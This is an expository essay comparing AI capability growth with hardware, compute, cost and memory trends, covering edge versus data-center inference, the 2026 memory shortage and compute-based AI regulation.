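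Naam also says that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose slowly between June and October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The fit is rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but it suggests that OpenAI's results are compatible with Naam's claim, because agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming dependable at short ones.

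### Growth rates side by side

With these reservations, the capability record can go next to the hardware series from earlier sections.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers shipped | 2012 to 2021 | 1.07-fold | 11 years |
| World computing capacity | 1986 to 2007 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| AI computing power sold | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
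| Training compute, notable models | Since 2010 | 4.1-fold | 6 months |
| Training compute, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| 50% time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 3.6-fold | 6.4 months |
| 50% time horizon, January 2026 estimate | Since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months |
| Time horizon, November 2026 estimate | Recent models | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

If the time horizon is proportional to some power of a hardware quantity, the exponent is the logarithm of the horizon's growth factor divided by the logarithm of the hardware's. From 2019 to 2025, the exponent for the training compute of leading language models was ln 3.6 / ln 5, or about 0.8. Ten times as much training compute would then go with a horizon about six times as long, which is believable.

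For microcontroller shipments the exponent is about 20, so doubling the number of microcontrollers would have to make the horizon nearly a million times longer. No plausible mechanism does that, so microcontroller shipments can't account for the capability curve.

Training compute could explain the horizon's growth up to 2025, but it fits recent years less well. The horizon's growth rose from 3.6-fold a year to roughly sevenfold or tenfold, while training compute grew at the same rate or more slowly. Either other inputs became more important or each increase in computing power began to extend the horizon more. Developers did start using a lot of computing power in a new way, by training models to reason at length and letting them do so before answering.

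Even a perfect match between growth rates would be weak evidence of causation. Any two quantities that grow steadily will rise together, as critics of Kurzweil's charts pointed out. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue therefore tracks the time horizon about as well as training compute does. The influence probably runs in both directions, since better models bring in revenue, which developers spend on chips to train better models.

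The experiments behind scaling laws give better evidence, because researchers can change the amount of computation while keeping the method the same. In 2020 a team at OpenAI did this with language models and found that the error in predicting text was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times as much computation cut the error by about 11%. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that OpenAI later found a similar regularity for the computation a model uses while answering. These experiments show that concentrated computing power causes improvement, but researchers have to test the finished model to find out how much an 11% smaller error helps on a real task.

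### Twenty-one years of growth without general AI

The period from 1986 to 2007 offers a second test. Hilbert and López estimate that world computing capacity grew about 270,000-fold, and that application-specific chips, including the microcontrollers in cars and appliances, gained capacity faster than general-purpose computers. Intelligent machines had not arrived by 2007, which suggests that this kind of growth is not enough to produce them.

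AI systems got better at specific tasks. Deep Blue won at chess, dictation software became usable, and in 2007 six driverless cars finished a course through a mock town in a contest run by the US military. Programs that plan schedules and delivery routes also improved greatly. Hernandez and Brown describe a set of 1,892 such problems on which, with the hardware held fixed, software became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years. Hardware became about 1,500 times more efficient over the same period. But even a million-fold speedup would not enable a scheduling program to do anything except make schedules. None of these systems could take on a new kind of task from a written request, as GPT-4 later could.

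Nobody kept an index of general AI capability in those decades, so "little progress" is a judgment. Still, GPT-2, the earliest model in METR's record, dates from 2019 and had a time horizon of about two seconds.

People who trust hardware trends can reasonably reply that neural networks needed a certain amount of computing power before they worked well. Hardware growth would then produce no visible results until it passed that level, and many afterward. The strongest support comes from cases where an old method began to work on new hardware. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used an algorithm from the 1980s to train a plain neural network to read handwritten digits. A graphics chip made the training dozens of times faster, and the network beat every published result. AlexNet's 2012 design also descended from networks of the late 1980s.

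Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. By a rough calculation, a 1997 personal computer that managed 100 million useful operations a second would have needed about 160 years. Training it on two graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each, took less than a week.

The computation needed for a given result can fall as methods improve, however. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's results with one forty-fourth of the computation. With those methods, the 1997 computer could have finished in less than four years. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, which could do about a trillion operations a second, could have trained the original AlexNet in about six days. But researchers then lacked the confidence to use a supercomputer that way, and they lacked the data, because the ImageNet photographs didn't appear until 2009.

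Some researchers see thresholds in language models as well. In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei listed abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps result from how the answers are scored. If an answer needs ten correct steps, a model that gets 80% of steps right succeeds 11% of the time, and one that gets 98% right succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement at single steps then looks like a sudden leap, though the leap is real for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

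The threshold reply explains the quiet decades fairly well, but it doesn't justify the argument based on the spread of processors. If one instruction counts as one operation, all the world's computers in 1986 combined could have trained AlexNet in 11 minutes. The world total had passed the threshold a quarter of a century before anyone trained the network. Training it depended on how much computing power one research group could afford and use on one program.

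### How consumer electronics helped

Mass-market computing still helped AI indirectly, in at least three ways.

The clearest link between hardware growth and AI is that graphics chips for video games became the first AI accelerators. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general arithmetic, and both Cireşan's group and AlexNet's designers used ordinary gaming cards. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) credited graphics chips with faster progress in several areas of AI. Games remained Nvidia's larger business until its financial year 2023, when data centers overtook them. But the gaming chips went mostly into PCs and consoles, so with just as many gamers, they would have been developed even if there had been far fewer microcontrollers.

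Phone buyers helped fund chip factories, much as gamers helped fund chip design. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for both Apple and Nvidia, got 48% of its revenue from smartphones in 2020. Apple's phones used TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2018, and Nvidia's main AI accelerator used it in 2020. Phones began using the 5-nanometer process in 2020, and Nvidia's H100, which uses a version of it, came out in 2022. Phone buyers helped pay for each new process while engineers were still learning to use it. Sales of PCs and servers might eventually have paid for the same factories, so phone sales probably made advanced chips available sooner but weren't essential to their development.

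Chips for connected devices and cars contributed much less, making up 8% and 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020. Most microcontrollers come from older factories that can't make AI accelerators.

The third link is the text that people write online. OpenAI drew about 60% of the training examples for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, from a filtered copy of the public web. Another 22% came from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. Without hundreds of millions of people writing online, developers would have had little text except books and newspapers. This link depends on networks more than the other two do, and it is probably the best evidence that connecting the world made AI more capable. However, people wrote this text on PCs and phones, while a connected thermostat adds temperature readings, which teach a language model almost nothing.

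Embedded processors played a supporting role, since the web could not run without disk drives, routers and data center cooling systems, which all contain them. But a necessary component may not be a useful predictor of AI progress, and the timing also doesn't fit. Smartphone shipments peaked in 2016, and microcontroller shipments grew slowly over the years when language models improved fastest.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms

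Several studies have estimated how much of AI's progress came from hardware. Katja Grace studied chess, Go and several other fields in 2013 and estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. For chess and Go, she used published estimates of how much doubling the hardware improved playing strength and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Hernandez and Brown report her warning that the estimates probably overstate the contribution of algorithms, because people measure progress most carefully in fields where it is fast.

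Hernandez and Brown used a more direct method, training later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet (79.1% with five guesses per picture) and counting the operations this took. The number of operations fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, compared with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law. The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold.

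They also estimated that the largest experiments used 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012, and 7.5 million times as much effective compute. Algorithms account for the 25-fold difference. Korinek reports that, over a longer period, training compute doubled every six months, or grew 16-fold every two years. Moore's law accounts for only a twofold increase in two years. The remaining eightfold came from spending, which almost tripled every year. Algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year.

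Since these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total. The table shows these shares for both studies and for the factors that Genewein and colleagues use, with their lower and higher estimates for algorithms.

| Estimate | Better chips | More chips and longer runs | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012 to 2018 | 13% | 67% | 20% |
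| Korinek, 2010s and early 2020s | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Genewein and colleagues, algorithms 3-fold | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Genewein and colleagues, algorithms 6-fold | 13% | 29% | 58% |

Estimates of the algorithms' share vary widely, but better chips account for about a sixth or less in every row. Forecasters usually cite the trend behind the chips' share, in which each chip or dollar provides more computing. Most of the growth in hardware came from companies buying more of it. A forecaster in 2012 who extended Moore's law perfectly would have predicted an eightfold increase by 2018, but the actual increase was 300,000-fold.

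The shares don't show what would have happened if one factor had been missing. Brundage describes several ways hardware and software depend on each other. Faster hardware lets an existing algorithm handle more data, and new software lets programmers spread a job over more chips. Some algorithms may save computation only in very large models, in which case part of the share credited to algorithms could equally be credited to hardware.

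### Whether progress is still speeding up

Those studies mostly cover years in which people did nearly all AI research. In late 2026 researchers began to argue about whether AI systems were speeding up their own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined results from unreleased models. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

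Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain.

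If METR is right, forecasts based only on hardware would have missed most of the recent change. But outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

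The measured rate of progress also depends on which models are counted. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Including unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. METR acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. For example, if an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, progress looks 1.9 times as fast, but if the normal pace was 14 points, the speedup was only about 1.4 times.

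Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about computing power, unless other inputs, such as staff and data, accounted for most of the effect. The combined growth rate in Todd's revenue figures would also have risen even if neither company had sped up, because Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

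The evidence suggests some acceleration at Anthropic, probably with AI as a substantial cause, but it doesn't show that the whole field is moving twice as fast. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and agents' success at OpenAI varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

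Even a research speedup that comes from AI labor depends on chips in data centers. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, it was at least $23,000 a day. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress could not have doubled in speed if a shortage of computing power for experiments were already a severe limit, but he thinks the shortage could become one later.

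## Whether AI is becoming cheap enough to run everywhere

A cheap device can give its owner access to AI by running a model itself or by sending requests over a network to a data center and showing the answers. Moravec had the first approach in mind when he proposed that manufacturers copy finished programs into cheap robots. So far, networks have brought AI to many more people. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about a fifth of the people online, and nearly all the computing happened in data centers.

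### Running a model locally or over a network

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip usually has to read nearly all the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, from memory. In a data center, the chip can process many users' requests together, which is called batching, so one reading can serve them all. A phone reads the same parameters to produce one token for one person. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that data center chips got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when processing 64 requests at once as when processing one.

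Data centers have a cost advantage that a better phone chip can't remove, but who pays also depends on where the model runs. The developer of a model that runs in a data center pays for every answer and has to recover the cost through subscriptions or advertising. When a model runs on a phone, the phone's owner has already bought the chip and pays only for electricity, so the company that supplied the model pays nothing when people use it.

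Delay matters most to machines that move. A car on a highway covers about 30 meters a second, so it would travel nine meters if it had to wait 0.3 seconds for a data center to recognize a pedestrian. A chatbot's answer takes several seconds to write, so the network lengthens the wait only slightly, and the data center's faster chips often save more time than the network adds.

A local model can summarize a patient's notes without sending them to another company, and it works in a tunnel or on a farm without coverage. A model on a provider's servers needs a connection for every request, and a fault there can stop it for everyone at once. But the provider can give all its users a better model overnight, even those with five-year-old phones.

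Many products split the work between the device and a server. A voice assistant listens for its wake phrase with a small program on the device and usually sends the speech that follows to a server. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite MimiClaw, an AI agent program designed for a $5 chip. Such a chip is much too small to run a capable language model, so a server has to run the model.

### Prices of chips and prices of answers

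The average microcontroller sold for 85 cents in 2014, and IC Insights expected the price to fall to 72 cents by 2019, according to Design & Reuse. The price fell faster than expected, to 64 cents. It dropped again in 2020, then rose by 10% in 2021, which Semiconductor Digest (2022) describes as the largest increase in more than 25 years. TechInsights forecast an average price of $1.01 for 2025.

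Part of the rise since 2021 may come from a change in what analysts count, but even if all of it is real, $1.01 is about an eighth less than the 2014 price after adjusting for US inflation. Buyers also get more for their money, because most chips sold now are 32-bit. Still, the average price is not heading toward zero, though Bell and Gray expected it to. Packaging and testing probably set a minimum price for any chip, however little silicon it contains.

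The price of AI has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying analysis found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the price of running whole benchmarks and found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and software engineering.

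| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Average price of a microcontroller, 2014 to 2025 | Up 1.6% |
| Computing performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | Up 49% |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | Down 5- to 10-fold |
| Price per token at a given score, 2023 to 2025 | Down 9- to 900-fold |

Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of the fall in AI prices. *The Price of Progress* also attributes the fall to better algorithms and economic forces, which would include competition among providers. Some of the price cuts could therefore come from providers accepting lower profits, and cuts of that kind can't continue indefinitely.

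The estimates differ partly because the price of an answer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a math question in 500 tokens, for half a cent. A newer one costs $1 per million but uses 10,000 tokens because it reasons before answering, for one cent. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the price per answer has doubled. If the newer model is right more often, the price of a given quality may still have fallen. The cost of running a benchmark includes the extra tokens, so it is a better guide to what users pay than the price per token.

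*The Price of Progress* also notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models. Users who are content with last year's performance pay much less every year, while those who always want the best model may pay more. Prices could also fall more slowly in the future. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

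These prices matter for cheap products that use AI. Suppose a talking lamp gets ten questions a day for ten years. At a hundredth of a cent each, the answers cost its maker $3.65, several times the price of its microcontroller. If the price of an answer falls tenfold, the total drops to 37 cents, and the chip and radio become the main expense again.

### What fits in a device's memory

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is

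M = N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Developers can shrink it by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 different values, and the model needs 3 × 10⁹ × 4 / 8 bytes, or 1.5 gigabytes.

Typical microcontrollers have between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes of memory. The table shows the largest model that could fit in each device at 4 bits per parameter, calculated by applying the formula in reverse.

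| Device | Memory | Most parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 1 megabyte | 2 million |
| Expensive phone | 12 gigabytes | 24 billion |
| Top gaming graphics card | 32 gigabytes | 64 billion |
| Apple M4 Max desktop computer | 128 gigabytes | 256 billion |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators | 1,128 gigabytes | 2.3 trillion |

The practical limits are lower, since the device also needs memory for the conversation and its other programs. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) limited their tests on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra to models of up to 9 billion parameters, because larger ones typically need more than a phone can spare.

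A 3-billion-parameter model is 1,500 times too large for the microcontroller in the table, and even with enough memory it would run too slowly. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 6 billion operations. A chip that does 100 million operations a second would need about a minute per token and more than three hours for a 200-token answer.

Microcontrollers can still run much smaller neural networks. Google's software for such chips comes with an example that recognizes the spoken words "yes" and "no" using a model of about 20 kilobytes. Weiser's imaginary alarm clock of 1991 had exactly that vocabulary. MLPerf Tiny, a set of test tasks published in 2021, shows what engineers expect from small chips:

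- Recognizing ten spoken words, with a model of about 53 kilobytes.
- Detecting whether a small picture contains a person, with about 325 kilobytes.
- Sorting tiny pictures into ten categories, with about 96 kilobytes.
- Noticing when a machine makes an unusual sound, with about 270 kilobytes.

The required accuracy was 80% for detecting people and 90% for recognizing spoken words. These programs learned from examples, so they can do things that no engineer could write down as rules, but each does only one job. A sensor that detects the sound of a worn pump bearing may save a factory a lot of money even if it can do nothing else.

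Phones are large enough to run language models. Apple and Google both supply models of roughly 3 billion parameters for their newer phones, which use them for jobs such as summarizing messages. Apple sends harder requests to its data centers. Ehsani and colleagues compared eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and judged that one with 3 billion best balanced answer quality against energy use. They also tested a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It stored about 7 billion parameters but used about as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 or 2 billion.

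Memory also limits speed. If a phone can read 75 gigabytes a second from memory and each token requires reading a 1.5-gigabyte model, the phone can't produce more than 50 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. That is faster than people read, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take more than three minutes to start its answer.

Cars have more room and more electrical power. Tesla's 2019 driving computer could do 144 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's Thor, which carmakers began to install in 2025 as they merged ECUs, can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H100. Thor reads its memory at less than a tenth of the H100's speed, so it would be a poor substitute in a data center. But a car's computer only has to process the car's own surroundings, and it can't wait for a network.

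### Energy per answer

Most measurements suggest that running a small model on a phone does not save energy. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) ran three families of models on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an Nvidia A100 accelerator. They tested each family in two sizes, from 1 to 4 billion parameters, and at 2, 4 and 6 bits per parameter, for a total of 18 versions. They asked each version to write 100, 500 or 1,000 words about a popular Wikipedia topic.

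On average, the phones used three times as much energy per token as the server did when it handled 100 requests together. When the server handled one request at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as it did with batching. The saving therefore came from sharing the server, and someone who rents one for private use would use less energy with a phone. On both phones, the 4-bit versions of the models used the least energy, less even than the more compressed 2-bit versions.

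Guégain and Coignion also estimated carbon emissions and attributed 88 to 90% of the local impact to making the phone. The Pixel's figures show why. Making it emits about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and its battery holds 17.8 watt-hours and lasts for about 1,000 charges. That comes to 3.1 grams for every watt-hour the battery delivers over its life, compared with perhaps 0.4 grams from generating the electricity. This calculation assumes that people replace a phone when its battery wears out. If they would have replaced it anyway, the extra charging adds almost no manufacturing emissions, and most of the local impact disappears.

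Battery life is another reason to prefer running a model on a server instead of a phone. *EnerInfer* (2026) found that polishing a piece of text with a model on the phone drew at least 1.38 times as much of the phone's power as sending the text to a server.

Larger local machines can run larger models, but slowly. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) asked models to draw and discuss diagrams of cause and effect. On a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, the best versions of four downloadable models passed 53 to 76% of the tests and took 150 to 260 seconds per query. Three models accessed over a network passed 83 to 89% and took 17 to 51 seconds. The estimated energy per query was 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours on the Mac and 1.6 in the data center. The data center figure comes from published estimates, not measurements, and the models differed, so the comparison shows what a user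 would experience rather than which hardware is better.

### How far local models trail the best ones

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the largest test of how much work local models could take over. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 local models, defined as models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each token. Half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the rest came from a set of reasoning problems. For the conversations, another AI system compared each local model's answer with that of a much larger model, and a win or tie counted as success.

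At least one of the 20 local models succeeded on 88.7% of the questions, but to match that rate a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. On a test with ten choices per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The local models were far better than random, but the example shows how much counting a success by any model can raise the score.

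The success rate of the best single model, which is a fairer measure, rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. This is fast progress, although the 2025 model has 120 billion parameters and needs about 60 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on an expensive desktop computer but not on a phone. All the questions in the main test needed only one reply, and long tasks of the kind METR measures are harder.

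Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day in which software sent each of 80.2 million questions either to a small local model or to a large one in a data center. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending every question to the large model. They attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models. A provider could run the same small models in its own data center, batch the requests and probably save even more, so the result supports using small models more than it supports running them locally.

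The gap can also be measured in time. Using four measures of performance and data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models overall. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. That seven-month lag left EXAONE 13 percentage points behind xAI's Grok 4, which scored 87% in the same July.

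Epoch AI has also measured the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these models are too large to run on any consumer device.

| Models | Lag behind the best | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, any size, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Open-weight, any size, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities |
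| One gaming graphics card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Four measures |
| Phone, April 2026 | 23 months | One coding test |

The four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points on the index, according to Epoch AI. At the usual pace of 15 points a year, gaining eight points would take about six months, so the lag in months depends partly on how fast the leading models are improving. The figure for cyber capabilities comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

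The phone figure is the least reliable. The investor Tunguz claims that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 23 months earlier. He bases the comparison on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that developers have known for years. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use is probably longer than the table shows in every row, especially this one.

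If these lags stay constant, a phone owner's local model will keep improving quickly but never catch up. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, open-weight models fell slightly further behind.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Data centers and devices also compete for memory chips. MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026) explains that AI companies were buying huge quantities of high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind used with accelerators, and that manufacturers gave it priority over the memory in consumer devices. Micron, one of the three main makers, has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of the ordinary kind, so the same silicon could have made about three gigabytes for phones and PCs.

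Forecasters underestimated the effect on phones more than once.

| Date | Estimate | Change in phone shipments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | IDC forecast for 2026 | Down 0.9 to 5.2% |
| February 2026 | IDC forecast for 2026 | Down 12.9% |
| October 2026 | Counterpoint, preliminary, for July to September | Down 20% |

*Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch* (Kundu, 2026) reports the two IDC forecasts. IDC had labeled the lower end of its November range "pessimistic". *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that shipments were the lowest for that quarter since 2012. Counterpoint attributed the fall primarily to memory prices. In November, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reported a similar decline in full-year shipments of phones'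 main processors.

Rising memory prices hurt poorer phone buyers most. *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (Lamba, 2026) reports IDC's February forecast that the average phone would cost $523, up 14%, and that phones under $100 would become permanently uneconomical. Makers had been selling 171 million of those a year, about one phone in seven. IDC's figures imply that people would spend almost the same total as in 2025, about $575 billion, for 13% fewer phones. IDC expected the steepest regional fall, 20.6%, in the Middle East and Africa. Higher prices would put phones further out of reach for people who have mobile coverage but can't afford a device.

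Notebook sales suffered too, according to Wang. Li (2026) reports in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* that higher costs weakened mass-market sales of phones and PCs and widened the gap between premium brands and makers of cheap devices. Graphics cards also became more expensive, which makes local models harder to run. When Epoch AI measured the lag for gaming cards, a suitable card cost under $2,500.

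Memory is a much smaller part of the price of a car, so higher memory prices should put off fewer buyers. Shortages are a greater danger to carmakers. In 2021 they built millions fewer vehicles than planned because they couldn't get enough chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. A shortage of memory could stop a production line in the same way.

IDC expected shipments to recover by 2% in 2027 and 5.2% in 2028, which would still leave them below the 2025 level. It also expected memory prices to stabilize by mid-2027, but Wang later reported projections that they would keep rising through 2027. AI systems kept improving while the number of new phone processors fell.

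### Wider access and better leading models

The same improvements that make a given capability cheaper also help the richest developers build something better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training, which buys b operations, and the trained model reaches performance p:

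b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve over time. Reaching a given level of performance therefore takes less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also yields better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a reduction of more than 200-fold. The price performance of AI chips reportedly doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Over four years, these two trends together would cut the cost about 160-fold, which explains most of the fall.

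Epoch AI estimates that, for current models, algorithmic efficiency increases sixfold a year and computing per dollar increases 49% a year. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability to about a ninth each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million a year from now.

- A company with $1 million can afford it after about 2.1 years.
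- A person with $10,000 can afford it after about 4.2 years.
- By then the original developer, still spending $100 million, has 10,000 times as much effective compute as it started with.

The developer's advantage over the person remains a factor of 10,000. If the developer also raises its spending 2.5-fold a year, the advantage grows to a factor of more than 400,000. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to pull ahead in this way. Leaders also keep many of their best algorithms secret.

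Small developers can catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and voice controls that only have to recognize a fixed set of commands. Many uses of embedded processors have a similar limit on useful performance. Once a cheap chip can recognize every command for an oven, a data center can't do the job any better. In trading or lawsuits, however, a slightly better system can win nearly everything, so users will keep paying for the best.

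This helps explain why people confuse the spread of AI with its growing capability. Efficiency drives both, so they tend to happen together, but the access effect alone would give everyone existing capabilities without adding new ones.

### Rules based on computing power

Some laws single out AI models for extra scrutiny based on the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law passed in 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

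The access effect makes a fixed limit on training computation less effective over time. Training the original GPT-4 took about twice the European limit of 10²⁵ operations. If the necessary computation falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 216 in three years, and a developer could then match GPT-4 with about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the limit. That would take roughly 70,000 hours on one H100, which would cost about $175,000 to rent at $2.50 an hour. Lowering the limit to 10²³ would cover many universities and small companies, most of which are doing nothing dangerous.

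Pilz and colleagues nevertheless argue for overseeing the largest users of computing power. If the most capable models are the first to acquire dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, developers above the limit on computing power will usually encounter those abilities first. Governments could require these developers to test their models and share what they find. On this view, the limit is meant to give early warning, leaving time to respond before others can build models with the same abilities.

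The argument has exceptions, some of which Pilz and colleagues raise. Specialized models can be dangerous at a small scale. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, and similar tools might help someone design a pathogen. Developers can also improve results by using more computation while a model answers, which isn't covered by a limit on training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* similarly says that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a capability, because of models that reason at length.

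The largest exception is the release of open-weight models. A user who downloads one gets its capabilities without paying for any training, and the developer can't take it back. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before a new hacking ability is freely available. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their own better models during such a period to find and fix weaknesses. They think this may work for software but could fail in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for something a weaker one helped create. For biology, they recommend controls on physical inputs, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.
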